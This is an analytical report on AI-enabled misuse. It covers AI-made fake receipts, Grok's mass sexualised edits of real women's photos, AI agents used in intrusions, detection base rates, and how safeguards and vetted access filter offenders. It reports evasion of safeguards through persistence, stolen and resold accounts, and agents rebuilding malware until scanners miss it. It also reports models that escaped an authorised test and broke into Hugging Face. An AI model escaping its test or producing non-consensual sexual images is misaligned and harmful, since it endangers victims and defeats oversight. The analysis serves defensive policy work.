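In March 2025, ChatGPT gained an image generator that could render text accurately. AppZen, a company whose software checks employees' expense claims, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it caught that month. By September, AI-made receipts were 14 percent of the fraudulent documents it caught (FOX Business, *Workers using AI to scam their employers with phony expense receipts*). By mid-May 2026, the share was 70.8 percent (PYMNTS, 2026, *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud*).

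Before then, people had generally used templates from dubious websites, according to *Use of AI receipts in expense fraud soars* (Gaetano, 2026). The rise in AI's share therefore doesn't show that more people were cheating. AI's share would be 70.8 percent if AppZen caught 100 fakes a month in both years and about 71 of the later ones were AI-made. It would also be 70.8 percent if the 100 template fakes continued and 242 AI fakes were added, more than tripling the total. Part of the rise may also come from better detection, because AppZen began work on a tool for spotting chatbot-made receipts only after ChatGPT's new generator appeared (*When it comes to spotting fake receipts, it's AI vs AI*, The Star, 2025).

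The numbers behind the percentage are small. AppZen counted 1,471 AI-made receipts worth $148,143 from 745 employees at 174 companies, an average of about two receipts and $200 per employee. One employee submitted 45 fakes, and the largest total for one person was $12,900, according to Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*. At one very large company, 41 percent of those caught were repeat offenders. AppZen's co-founder said that fakes were still an "extremely small percentage" of all receipts.

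AI-made receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for template fakes. AppZen thinks employees choose small sums to stay below the limit under which companies approve claims automatically. AI may instead have attracted more casual cheats, who claim smaller expenses than committed fraudsters do, such as lunches rather than hotel rooms. The averages are consistent with both explanations.

A survey for Emburse, which also sells expense software, produced a far higher estimate. Four in ten American employees said they had used AI to make a fake receipt: 19 percent for a purchase that never happened, 15 percent to inflate a real one and 6 percent to replace a receipt they had lost. Excluding the last group, who may not have cheated anyone, leaves 34 percent. In Britain, 29 percent of employees admitted making or altering receipts with AI, according to Emburse's *Over a Quarter of UK Employees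 Admit to Using AI* (2026).

These answers are hard to reconcile with AppZen's count. Even if its 174 companies had only 1,000 employees each, the 745 people it caught would be 0.4 percent of the workforce. Detectors surely miss some fakes, and the survey asked whether people had ever done it, but a gap this large suggests that the survey's figure is too high. Both companies profit if employers worry about fake receipts, so neither is a neutral source.

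Practitioners disagree about whether fraud has grown. An expense-software executive wrote in Accounting Today that "AI isn't increasing fraud, but it is transforming how it occurs". A forensic investigator quoted in Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* believes that expense fraud is rising because people no longer need to master Photoshop to commit it. The executive's view is somewhat more credible because it runs against the commercial interest of a company that sells fraud detection, but neither offered a count. AppZen could settle much of the question by running the same detector on receipts from 2024 and 2026 and publishing the number of fakes per 100,000.

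General-purpose AI still seems likely to draw in some new forgers. Template websites had already removed most of the skill, but an employee had to look for one, and it is hard to pretend nothing is wrong when using a site built to fake receipts. A chatbot is already open on the employee's screen for other work. In Emburse's survey, 40 percent of those who had made fake receipts used AI tools that their employer paid for. These employees are more like the drifting offenders Goldsmith and Brewer describe than like LabHost's subscribers.

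Tenants who alter a payslip and drivers who add a dent to a photo of their car may do so only once in several years, so they have even less reason than employees who file expenses every month to know where forgers sell templates. A general-purpose model could therefore change their behaviour more. The sums are also larger, since a false payslip may secure a tenancy worth thousands. But landlords and insurers have more reason to check than an accounts department reviewing a $100 lunch.

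### Nudify apps and Grok

Nudify apps and websites, which turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude, demand little skill and existed for years before Grok could edit photographs. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) explains that their users still had to find a capable tool, upload a picture of the victim, generate the image in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, the tool, the victim's photographs and the audience were already in one place. A user replied to someone's post with a request, and Grok published the result in the same thread.

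The editing feature appeared on 29 December 2025. Two days later Elon Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok and owns X, shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Grok produced 311,762 images in the nine days before that post and over 4.4 million in the nine days after, as Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*. The New York Times used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, and reporters checked a selection by eye. The newspaper estimated that at least 1.8 million images sexualised women.

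The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that Musk had sued in 2023 over earlier research, classed 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. That proportion implies about 3 million sexualised images among the 4.6 million in the period it studied. CCDH also estimated that 23,000 sexualised images showed children. That estimate is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000. A third group, AI Forensics, found a share between the other two in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026).

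| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 images, 1–7 January | Sexualised images of women | 41% |
| CCDH | 20,000 images, 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 images, published on 5 January | People wearing very little | 53% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 50,041 conversations with images, 19 February to 27 March | A user asked for an intimate image of a real person and Grok made it | 3% |

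The January shares differ mainly because they are based on different definitions. None of the three measures how many of the people shown had objected or been asked, and some users, like Musk, edited pictures of themselves. But in a smaller sample of about 500 posts, nearly three-quarters were requests for non-consensual images of real women or minors, according to The Guardian.

### Why so many people joined in

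The skill required hardly changed between Christmas and New Year, so it can't explain the surge. The added convenience and the publicity came within two days of each other, so it is impossible to say how much each contributed.

The social setting probably mattered as well. A nudify app's customer works alone, whereas X users could see others make requests without consequences and copy them. According to the Guardian's summary, users coached one another and replied to women's selfies with requests to undress them. A private app is less useful to someone who wants to humiliate a woman in front of her followers. X's owner had also treated the feature as a joke, which may have made it seem acceptable.

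Forum users had gained little company or status from criminal chatbots, whereas Grok replied in public, so every request had an audience. MrDeepFakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, also had a community, but people had to seek it out. At its peak in 2023, it held 43,000 videos of 3,800 people. Grok's output in a single day was many times larger, though the totals are not strictly comparable because a video takes more work than an edited photograph.

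The surge resulted partly from xAI's decisions about Grok, and not every general-purpose image model would have had this effect. Hughes and colleagues distinguish harm that requires specialists to adapt a model from harm that a public model enables "out of the box", and they use Grok as their example of the second. They note that xAI had promoted the model as allowing sexualised content with very few restrictions.

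### Millions of images, but how many people?

None of the January estimates includes the number of users. The 1.8 million sexualised images could have come from 90,000 people making 20 each or 900,000 people making two each.

Fontana and colleagues did count accounts, but only for a later period. They collected a roughly random sample of Grok's public conversations, used an AI model to flag 2,643 likely cases, and had a person review each one. The reviewer confirmed 1,526 cases from 839 accounts, or 4.2 percent of the accounts that had asked for images. In 57 cases, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so those images may have been consensual.

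Most of the 839 accounts appeared once, but 170 repeat users made 56 percent of the images. The nine most active, about 1 percent of the accounts, made 20 percent, an average of 34 each. These figures understate the concentration, because a sample catches only some of each account's requests, so a person who appears once may have made dozens, and because one person can hold several accounts. In AppZen's receipts, too, many people cheated once or twice and a few did so constantly.

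### After the restrictions

On 8 January, X limited image generation through Grok's public account to paying subscribers, and the number of images fell sharply. About a week later, X said it would no longer let anyone use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing.

Charging for the feature may have put off people who only wanted to join in, much as booter customers gave up when they could no longer pay through PayPal. But Briefly's *Grok AI generated about 3m sexualised images this month, research says* (2026) reports that requests had peaked on 2 January, at 199,612, so the trend may already have been fading. Some users presumably continued in private, since the restrictions did not cover Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* cites reports that people could still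 use the app to undress real people in images.

Abuse on X continued but was less visible. Fontana and colleagues found cases throughout the five weeks they studied, all of which came after both restrictions. They counted only cases with an explicit request and a real person, while the January studies counted any sexualised picture, so their 3 percent does not mean that the restrictions eliminated nine-tenths of the problem. They have no comparable figures from before the restrictions and draw no conclusion about the trend.

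Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States opened investigations in January, and so did the European Commission, under the Digital Services Act, its law on large online platforms. Britain's regulator, Ofcom, can fine X up to 10 percent of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies in general that they had only weeks to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images.

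Regulators have more leverage over X than over the nudify trade, since X is one company with a great deal to lose. Fontana and colleagues cite a study of three forums for making such images, which found that a new American law did not reduce activity there. Forum members had sought out the tools, so they were presumably more determined than the average Grok user. X has been slow to help victims. In a 2024 audit, also cited by Fontana and colleagues, researchers reported test images to X as non-consensual nudity. X removed none of them within three weeks, although it quickly took down images they reported for breach of copyright.

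### When appearance proves nothing

An executive at SAP Concur, another expense-software company, told PYMNTS that it advises customers "Do not trust your eyes". The advice is prudent, but it comes from a vendor and isn't based on a test. Software can check for signs a person would miss. AppZen's *AI-generated fake receipts* lists sums that don't add up, differences from genuine receipts from the same shop, and traces an image generator leaves in the file. It gives no error rates for these checks.

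Error rates matter because fakes are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 receipts are fake, and a detector catches 95 percent of fakes but wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine receipts. It will flag 95 fakes and 999 genuine receipts, so more than nine in ten flagged receipts will come from innocent employees. The executive who wrote in Accounting Today said that his industry's newer tools flag about 1 percent of receipts as possibly AI-made. The detector in this example would flag about 1 percent even if almost no one was cheating.

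Checking a claim with whoever holds the original record is more reliable than examining the picture. If an employee claims a $60 dinner, the company's card statement shows whether a restaurant charged $60 on that date. This exposes invented purchases and inflated amounts, however realistic the receipt. It doesn't work for cash, and it doesn't expose employees who claim real purchases they made for private use. More than a quarter of the Americans in Emburse's survey admitted to passing off personal purchases as business ones.

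The employer, the tax authority or the bank that received the salary will have records that can confirm a payslip. A landlord can call the employer, as long as they don't take the phone number from the payslip. Such checks take time and need the applicant's permission, so many people have relied on a document's appearance instead.

Cryptographic signatures let the issuer vouch for a document without answering a call each time. The issuer's computer reduces the contents to a short string of characters, called a fingerprint, and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with a public key. If a forger changes one digit of a salary, the fingerprint no longer matches, and the forger can't make a new signature without the secret key. The chips in modern passports hold data signed this way. OnlyFake's products were only pictures, so a bank that reads the chip would reject them,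 but a bank that accepts a photograph of the printed page has no signature to check. A stolen passport still carries a valid signature, so the bank must also compare the customer's face with the photograph on the chip.

Provenance data apply the same idea to images. C2PA, an industry standard, attaches a signed record of how a file was made, and FOX Business reports that OpenAI's images carry one. The record can prove that a receipt came from an image generator, but its absence proves nothing, because many programs discard the record and many models never add it. Insurers could make better use of provenance by requiring photographs that the camera signs when it takes them. The signature would show that a picture was unaltered, but not how or when the damage happened.

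These checks do little to protect the women whose photographs Grok altered. A fake receipt fails once the company knows it is fake, but the women were humiliated even though everyone in the X threads could see that Grok had made the pictures.

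## Are the new misusers easier or harder to catch?

Novices who use general-purpose models often leave enough evidence to identify them, but someone has to notice them and find time to investigate. Signs of an offender can come from the tool's provider, the victim's systems, the offender's own devices or the movement of money. General-purpose models make offenders harder to pick out among a provider's customers and on a victim's systems, but the records that AI agents leave on an offender's computer can be unusually revealing. Police already know of more suspects than they arrest, so the novices' carelessness probably doesn't offset a large rise in their numbers.

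### Ten thousand people among a billion

The developer of a hosted model can watch how people use it, but nearly all users are honest. Suppose 10,000 of a billion users are misusers, and an automatic detector flags 99 percent of misusers and 0.1 percent of honest users. It flags 9,900 misusers and about a million honest users, so only about 1 percent of its flags are correct. Spending ten minutes checking each flag would take about 168,000 hours, a year's work for more than 90 people.

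A detector that caught every misuser would add only 100 correct flags. Reducing false alarms makes far more difference.

| Honest users flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 0.01% | 100,000 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 50% |
| 0.0001% | 1,000 | 91% |

Such low rates are hard to reach because some honest work closely resembles crime. OALABS, which analysed the logs of the man who broke into 14 companies, points out that a ransomware attack and an authorised test of a company's defences may differ only in who pays for the report. False alarms often hinder the people trying to catch intruders. OALABS' analysts set off several of Claude's policy warnings while building a program to read the man's logs. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a more serious case from July 2026, when the AI company Hugging Face was investigating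 a break-in and its main cloud model refused to analyse the evidence.

The intruder met few obstacles. In more than 1,000 sessions, Claude raised nine policy warnings and Codex one. Help Net Security reports that most of them came when he asked how to make money from the stolen data, after he had already broken in. The count covers only the warnings in his own logs, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have noticed more.

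Developers can catch persistent misusers by adding up flags across sessions, even if each session rarely raises one. If a misuser's session has a 1 percent chance of raising a flag and an honest user's session a 0.1 percent chance, then after 1,000 sessions the misuser has ten flags on average and the honest user one. A rule that acts on five flags would catch 97 percent of such misusers and only 0.4 percent of honest users with as many sessions. But the rule would miss people who drift into crime once and stop, since someone who commits a single fraud in ten sessions has only about a 10 percent chance of raising even one flag. It would also pick out professional security testers, who would raise flags much more often than the average honest user.

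Developers catch some serious offenders. Anthropic noticed the Chinese state-sponsored campaign in mid-September 2025, for example, though the group had some successes. Axios reports that the hackers in Talos's collection mostly used closed models, so developers could have seen much of what they did.

### The customers of a criminal service

Hardly anyone rents a phishing service for legitimate purposes. If 2,000 people subscribe and 90 percent of them are offenders, police who seize the customer list get 1,800 offenders and 200 false leads. A developer using a detector like the one above would have to check about 180,000 flags to find 1,800 offenders.

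The drawback is that investigators can't use the customer list until they seize it, because a criminal seller does not report customers to the police. SniperDz, a phishing service, was about ten years old when an Interpol-led operation dismantled it in 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Interpol Dismantles SniperDz Phishing-as-a-Service Platform*). Some customers had probably stopped offending years earlier, and others had had years to steal.

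Adding AI to a purpose-built crime tool does not remove this weakness. In June 2026 the FBI seized servers, Telegram bots and money from Outsider Enterprise, an AI-powered service that had used more than a million phishing addresses (Fadilpašić, 2026, *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*). Microsoft needed a court's permission to take the AI-assisted kit EvilTokens offline. London police arrested two alleged operators and had released both on bail by late September, according to Greig.

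Investigators naturally start with the people who run a crime service, and its customers may never be arrested. *Les autorités allemandes font tomber Kratos* (Claessens, 2026) describes Kratos, a phishing service that more than 1,800 criminals had rented. In July 2026, German and American authorities disabled over 200 of its servers and arrested its administrator. They may now be able to trace the customers.

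The LabHost case suggests that police arrest only a small share of a crime service's customers. Europol counted 37 arrests worldwide when police took over the site in April 2024, including four people linked to running it. The other 33 were fewer than 2 percent of the site's roughly 2,000 users, although police knew enough to send 800 users a summary of their own activity. Later arrests may have raised the share. Only four arrests accompanied the warnings to 75,000 booter users in April 2026, so difficulty identifying suspects was evidently not what kept the number of arrests low.

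### What reaches the victim

Hughes and colleagues explain that criminals who work in bulk reuse the same scripts, website text and spam templates, so defenders can filter for known patterns. If 2,000 customers of a phishing kit put up copies of one fake bank page, a single rule can block all of them. But customers of a general-purpose model can each make a different page and word every message differently.

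Hughes and colleagues found good evidence that, by the end of 2025, criminals on forums had begun using AI to disguise automated activity, particularly when running social media bots, promoting websites and carrying out romance scams. This still took considerable human effort, and the people who did it well had practised evading platforms' defences long before ChatGPT. The researchers found no credible account of AI making remote-control malware harder to detect.

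A later case suggests that this has changed, at least for the most capable attackers. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products recognised its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. New detection rules used to slow attackers down, but Anthropic warns that agents could now get round such rules faster than defenders can write them. A novice is unlikely to set up a system like this, but a kit seller might, and could then supply each customer with a different version of the malware.

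There is little public evidence on how well filters catch AI-written attacks. Lin and colleagues tested antivirus scanners on criminal chatbots' code in 2023, but both the models and the scanners have changed since. Filters also examine much more than wording, including where a message comes from and where it sends the victim, which rewriting the message does not change. In August 2025 Microsoft blocked a phishing campaign that had probably used AI-written code to disguise an attachment. The odd addressing of the emails and a link to a website already known for phishing helped Microsoft detect it.

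Agents can also leave recognisable patterns. *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks* (Smalley, 2026) reports that officials suspected Artex, the Chinese tool that the Seoul ringleader used, had been used in breaches of at least seven financial institutions. They had found 33 internet addresses connected with the attacks. If many intruders download the same agent software, defenders can learn to recognise it much as they recognise a kit. But people who download free software do not appear on a customer list. Microsoft has also linked Artex to a Chinese hacking group, so its traces do little to identify who was using it.

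### A CV among the evidence

Agents keep detailed records on the computer where they run. Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini all leave logs of the user's prompts, which Cisco Talos collects from attackers' machines. OALABS also recovered the tools its intruder's agents had used and the models' reasoning. An investigator who finds such logs may be able to read the whole offence in order, including the failures, whereas a phishing kit shows what the offender bought.

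The man who broke into 14 companies identified himself in these logs. He asked Claude to edit a CV that contained his full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. He later confirmed his home internet address to the agent while checking whether somebody had hacked one of his own machines. The researchers concluded that he was probably a young man in Addis Ababa. His active hours matched the city's working day, according to flyingpenguin's *Mythos Buster*.

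Prompt logs can also prove intent, which a chatbot account alone does not. The bulk emailer in Talos's collection asked the model whether the project was legal and was told that the planned messages to people who had never signed up were "phishing-adjacent". The emailer disputed this and carried on, and would find it hard to claim later that nobody had raised the problem. Another offender ran an agent that kept a diary of its attacks on victims. Customers of a phishing kit seldom have to explain their plans, so their computers are less likely to contain a record of their intentions.

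Experienced criminals make mistakes too. Anthropic describes a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate who exposed the address of a working server and several access codes. Careless people are over-represented in the known logs, so we can't tell from them how common such mistakes are. Vu and colleagues have better evidence that young, unskilled offenders take few precautions. They observed everyone who visited the seized booter sites, and the customers hardly ever hid their internet addresses.

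So far, AI seems to have done more to disguise attacks than to hide the people behind them. A model could teach a novice to hide better, but only if the novice thinks to ask. The intruder in Addis Ababa had two agents that could have explained what a CV would reveal, but he used one of them to improve the CV's wording.

### A competent attack by an unknown person

Investigators used to treat the quality of an attack as a clue to who was responsible, because few beginners could carry out a good one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 experts and 1,000 novices each attempt one intrusion, and that 90 percent of the experts and 1 percent of the novices do it competently. Experts are then responsible for 90 of the 100 competent attacks. If AI agents raise the novices' rate to 30 percent, experts are responsible for only 90 of 390 competent attacks, or 23 percent, and an investigator who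 assumes that a competent attack came from an expert will usually be wrong.

Anthropic similarly concluded from its own cases that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. Poor work is a slightly better guide, since experts have little reason to make beginners' mistakes unless they want to mislead investigators.

An intrusion may have no criminal behind it. In July 2026 an autonomous system broke into Hugging Face and carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) compared it to the "agentic attacker" that the industry had been predicting, but the company could not tell which model was responsible. According to Talos, the intruders were models that had escaped from an authorised test in which the testers had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, an origin that the skill of the attack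 would not have revealed.

Investigators can rely more on choices the agent does not make, such as the targets, the language of private notes, when a person gives instructions, and the servers and domain names that person has used before. Each of these clues has become a little less reliable. An agent can work all night, so the times of the prompts reveal more about the person than the times of the attacks. A model can write to victims in perfect French, but one password thief in Talos's collection also wrote working notes in French, which suggests it was the thief's own language. Talos cautions that language alone does not establish nationality or location.

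Older records are harder to fake. Talos found registration details and complaints about the bulk emailer's website from 2009 to 2011, when it was harvesting people's address books. The emailer told the model that the recipients were former users, and the model accepted this, but the site's history cast doubt on it. The software alone would have looked like a new project, with no sign of the emailer's career of more than fifteen years.

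The registered holder of an AI account may be innocent of its misuse. The copy of Claude that OALABS examined had belonged to a web developer. An attacker broke into the developer's server on 2 February 2026 and two weeks later copied the whole server to a machine the attacker controlled. The logs contain sessions from both people, so anyone who looked up the account holder would have found the developer. In another case, Anthropic reports, attackers used a company's stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Hughes and colleagues also found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts. A hosted model's records are therefore good evidence of what somebody did, but investigators need other evidence to identify that person.

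### Accomplices and payments

Collecting the money exposes offenders whichever tool they used. The cryptocurrency miner in Talos's collection left a record of payments to a wallet, and a fraudster who receives a bank transfer needs an account in somebody's name. Customers of a criminal service face an additional risk because they have paid the seller, and police may seize the seller's records.

The Seoul ring shows how criminals' dealings with other people can help police catch them. 박 reports that the investigation began in June 2026, when one victim company complained. Police first caught five accomplices, and in early October they caught a man in his twenties who had given instructions over Telegram. They then analysed the hacking records, identified the alleged ringleader and arrested him on 15 October.

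An offender may need accomplices to telephone victims and demand money. If a model takes over that work, the offender has fewer partners who could make a mistake or talk to the police. A novice who learns from a chatbot also has no teacher who knows what they are planning. But the money still has to pass through a bank or cryptocurrency exchange, which may be able to identify the offender.

Both lone offenders and gangs benefit when victims don't report attacks. If each victim has an independent one-in-six chance of reporting, roughly the share in the Seoul case, an offender who attacks one company has an 83 percent chance of facing no complaint, while one who attacks 60 is almost certain to face at least one. An agent that lets an experienced offender attack more companies therefore also makes a police investigation more likely. A novice who stops after one or two victims may never be noticed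 by the police, even if the attack was careless.

### More arrests, lower risk

Suppose police can fully investigate 200 cases a year and there are 1,000 experienced offenders, each responsible for one case. An investigation ends in an arrest 20 percent of the time if the offender is experienced and 80 percent if the offender is a novice. Then 4,000 novices start offending, also with one case each, and police choose which cases to investigate at random.

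| | Investigations | Arrests | Novice's risk of arrest | Experienced offender's risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the novices | 200 | 40 | n/a | 4% |
| With novices, all cases equally long | 200 | 136 | 3.2% | 0.8% |
| With novices, whose cases take a quarter of the time | 500 | 340 | 8% | 2% |

Arrests more than triple in both cases with novices, which police could reasonably report as a success. But if all investigations take equally long, a careless novice is less likely to be arrested than a careful expert was before. The novices' carelessness offsets their numbers only if it also makes their cases much quicker to investigate. Experienced offenders benefit either way, because novices take up investigators' time. Police could avoid this by prioritising the most harmful cases, but they can no longer recognise an experienced offender by the quality of the attack.

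Cases against novices may not be much quicker. If the logs contain a suspect's CV, police don't have to work out who the suspect is, but they still have to obtain records from companies, prove the offence and sometimes arrest a person in another country. Reading the evidence also takes longer when an agent has produced a thousand sessions of it. AI can speed up the reading. OALABS had Claude write a program to sort the logs, and Seoul police built their own AI system to analyse evidence, but these tools don't speed up requests to foreign police forces.

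South Korean police make an arrest in fewer than a quarter of hacking cases and seem to have little spare capacity. If cases doubled, the same staff would have to make twice as many arrests to keep that rate, so the average case would have to take half as much work.

On this evidence, a novice with a general-purpose model is easier to convict than an experienced criminal, but not necessarily more likely to be arrested. A warning costs police much less than a prosecution, and the British search adverts suggest that warnings discourage some beginners. Warnings are easiest to send to customers of a seized criminal service, because police already have the customer list. To warn people who misuse a general-purpose model, someone would first have to separate them from the million honest people the detector also flagged.

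## Which misusers do safeguards and access limits keep out?

Safeguards mainly keep out people with little skill or little determination, so the offenders who remain are fewer but more dangerous on average. How much harm this prevents depends on whether the people turned away find another tool.

Refusing a request takes far less work than investigating a user, so developers can do it more freely. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent questions on some risky topics to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this happened in under 5 percent of sessions and that some of those requests were harmless. Nobody could investigate close to 5 percent of sessions, but an honest user who gets a weaker answer usually loses little.

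### A filter that changes the mix

If 900 novices and 100 skilled offenders wanted to misuse a model, and a safeguard stopped 80 percent of the novices and 20 percent of the skilled offenders, 180 novices and 80 skilled offenders would remain. The total would fall by 74 percent, while the skilled share would rise from 10 to 31 percent.

If each skilled offender does ten times as much harm as a novice, the safeguard cuts total harm from 1,900 units to 980, or by 48 percent. If each does a hundred times as much, the drop is only 25 percent, because nearly all the harm then comes from people the safeguard rarely stops. A measure that stopped half of each group would let through 500 people instead of 260, but in the tenfold case it would prevent slightly more harm than the safeguard does.

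In the tenfold case, the average harm per remaining offender doubles from 1.9 to 3.8 units. A developer that published its worst cases might therefore seem to be losing control even though total harm had almost halved.

These figures group people by skill, but whether real safeguards keep someone out probably depends on persistence as well. The man who broke into 14 companies had little skill, and ten policy warnings in more than 1,000 sessions did not stop him. A skilled programmer who was only curious might have given up at the first warning.

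### One model, several levels of access

Developers increasingly offer the same abilities under different conditions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's public models "block most cyber work", although ordinary users can still check their own code for flaws and fix known ones.

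Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access for security professionals. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak, with two.

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Investigating break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Proof of identity and a description of the work |
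| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised mock attacks | Evidence of security work, background checks on staff |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised mock attacks on critical infrastructure | In-depth review with the US government |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and adults | Defensive work, with fewer refusals on some models | Proof of identity and, for individuals, a physical security key |
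| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Authorised mock attacks, with specialised models | Separate approval and stronger verification |

Blue access, the lower level, does not necessarily give a misuser much more help with an attack than ordinary access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes an internal test of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into a working attack. The general-purpose model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 percent of them for ordinary users and 2 percent for users with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available only with Red access, completed 95 percent. The test counts responses to set requests, so it doesn't show how much help a persistent person could get over several weeks.

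OpenAI has restricted its next specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, further. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI is initially releasing it to a small number of approved customers because of fears that it could greatly strengthen cyberattacks.

These checks can confirm that an applicant has a real security career, but not that the applicant is honest. The alleged ringleader in Seoul had spent three years carrying out mock attacks for a security company, so he would have been a more plausible applicant than most beginners. The 15-year-old arrested in Tokyo would have been too young for Daybreak. Vetting therefore probably excludes novices more reliably than skilled offenders, as in the filter example. However, limiting the highest access levels to organisations also excludes many skilled people who work alone.

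Tiered access does much less to prevent fraud than hacking. Almost everyone has honest reasons to write a persuasive email or translate a message, so a developer could hardly reserve those abilities for vetted customers. Hacking abilities are easier to restrict because few people have an honest reason to break into a computer, and those who do can often prove it.

### Banned, resold and stolen accounts

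Banning an ordinary account is a weak penalty for anyone who can open another. If a developer banned an offender every ten days and each new subscription cost $20, replacing the accounts would cost about $60 a month, half the starting price of the phishing kit Tycoon 2FA. A ban is more serious for someone who had to show a passport to open the account, because a new identity is harder to get than a new email address. The passport check may also deter misusers who fear the police.

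But someone other than the person who passed the identity check may be using the account. Forum users buy and sell chatbot accounts, and the man with 14 victims used other people's copies of Claude. A beginner without criminal contacts is less likely to find a seller and more likely to pay one who delivers nothing. Resale therefore weakens identity checks most for offenders who already know other criminals.

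The vetted programmes also have rules that make stolen access less useful. Anthropic requires members to replace API keys, the codes that programs use to log in, at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow long-lived keys. Anthropic reported a case in which attackers used a company's stolen key for about three weeks. A seven-day limit would have made it useless about two weeks sooner. OpenAI forbids members from reselling Daybreak access or building it into products for outsiders. Most of these rules apply only to vetted members, so they do little to protect the far larger number of ordinary accounts.

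### Removing attack material from training

Account checks can't restrain people who run an open-weight model themselves. The Chinese company Moonshot released one such model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, but its safeguards did not stop it from helping when British and American government institutes tested it, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

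A developer could instead remove material about cyberattacks from the training data. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer's old model scores 30 percent on a hacking test, and that its new model would score 90 percent with the attack material and 80 percent without it. Removing the material prevents only 10 points of the 60-point gain. If the other 50 points come from better programming and reasoning, the developer can't remove them without making the model worse at ordinary work.

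A modest loss on single tasks can matter more in a long attack. If an attack consisted of five tasks as hard as those in the imagined test, and a model had one try at each, the removal would cut the new model's chance of completing all five from 59 to 33 percent. The old model's chance would be 0.2 percent. In this example, the removal makes the new model less dangerous, but still far more capable of an attack than the old one.

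If developers remove material from a model's training data, every copy of the model lacks it, so nobody has to tell misusers from honest users. This probably hinders novices more than experts, who can supply some of the missing knowledge themselves. It also makes the model less useful to defenders, who need to understand attacks to stop them.

### How much time does a limit buy?

A misuser whom one developer turns away may switch to an open-weight model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far such models trail the best public closed models, whose files are kept private. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability to when the open-weight model's files became public. The lag was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for its successor Kimi K3.1 Pro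 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, released in December 2026.

Open-weight models lag further behind the leading closed models in hacking than in general ability. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the general lag has averaged four months since January 2026. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, matched the scores of the leading closed models from six to seven months earlier on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index.

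The lag also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its files came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December, because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. If Kimi K3 had remained the best open-weight model from late July until K3.1 Pro replaced it, its lag would have grown from about three months to more than six. On any given day, a misuser therefore usually faces a longer lag than the release-day figures.

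Limiting access to hosted models provides this delay only for offences that older models can't help with. In a 2024 trial by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, an AI system already wrote phishing emails as effective as those written by human experts. Open-weight models have almost certainly passed that level, so restricting the newest hosted models does little to prevent phishing. It does more to prevent the most difficult intrusions, where half a year's progress can decide whether an attack succeeds.

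Skilled offenders can probably switch models easily, so a safeguard's effect depends mainly on what novices do. The table uses the filter example again, in which skilled offenders do ten times the harm of novices. It assumes that 90 percent of the skilled offenders whom the safeguard stops find another model that works just as well.

| Share of stopped novices who switch | Offenders remaining, out of 1,000 | Fall in total harm |
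|---|---|---|
| None | 278 | 39% |
| 10% | 350 | 35% |
| 50% | 638 | 20% |
| 90% | 926 | 5% |

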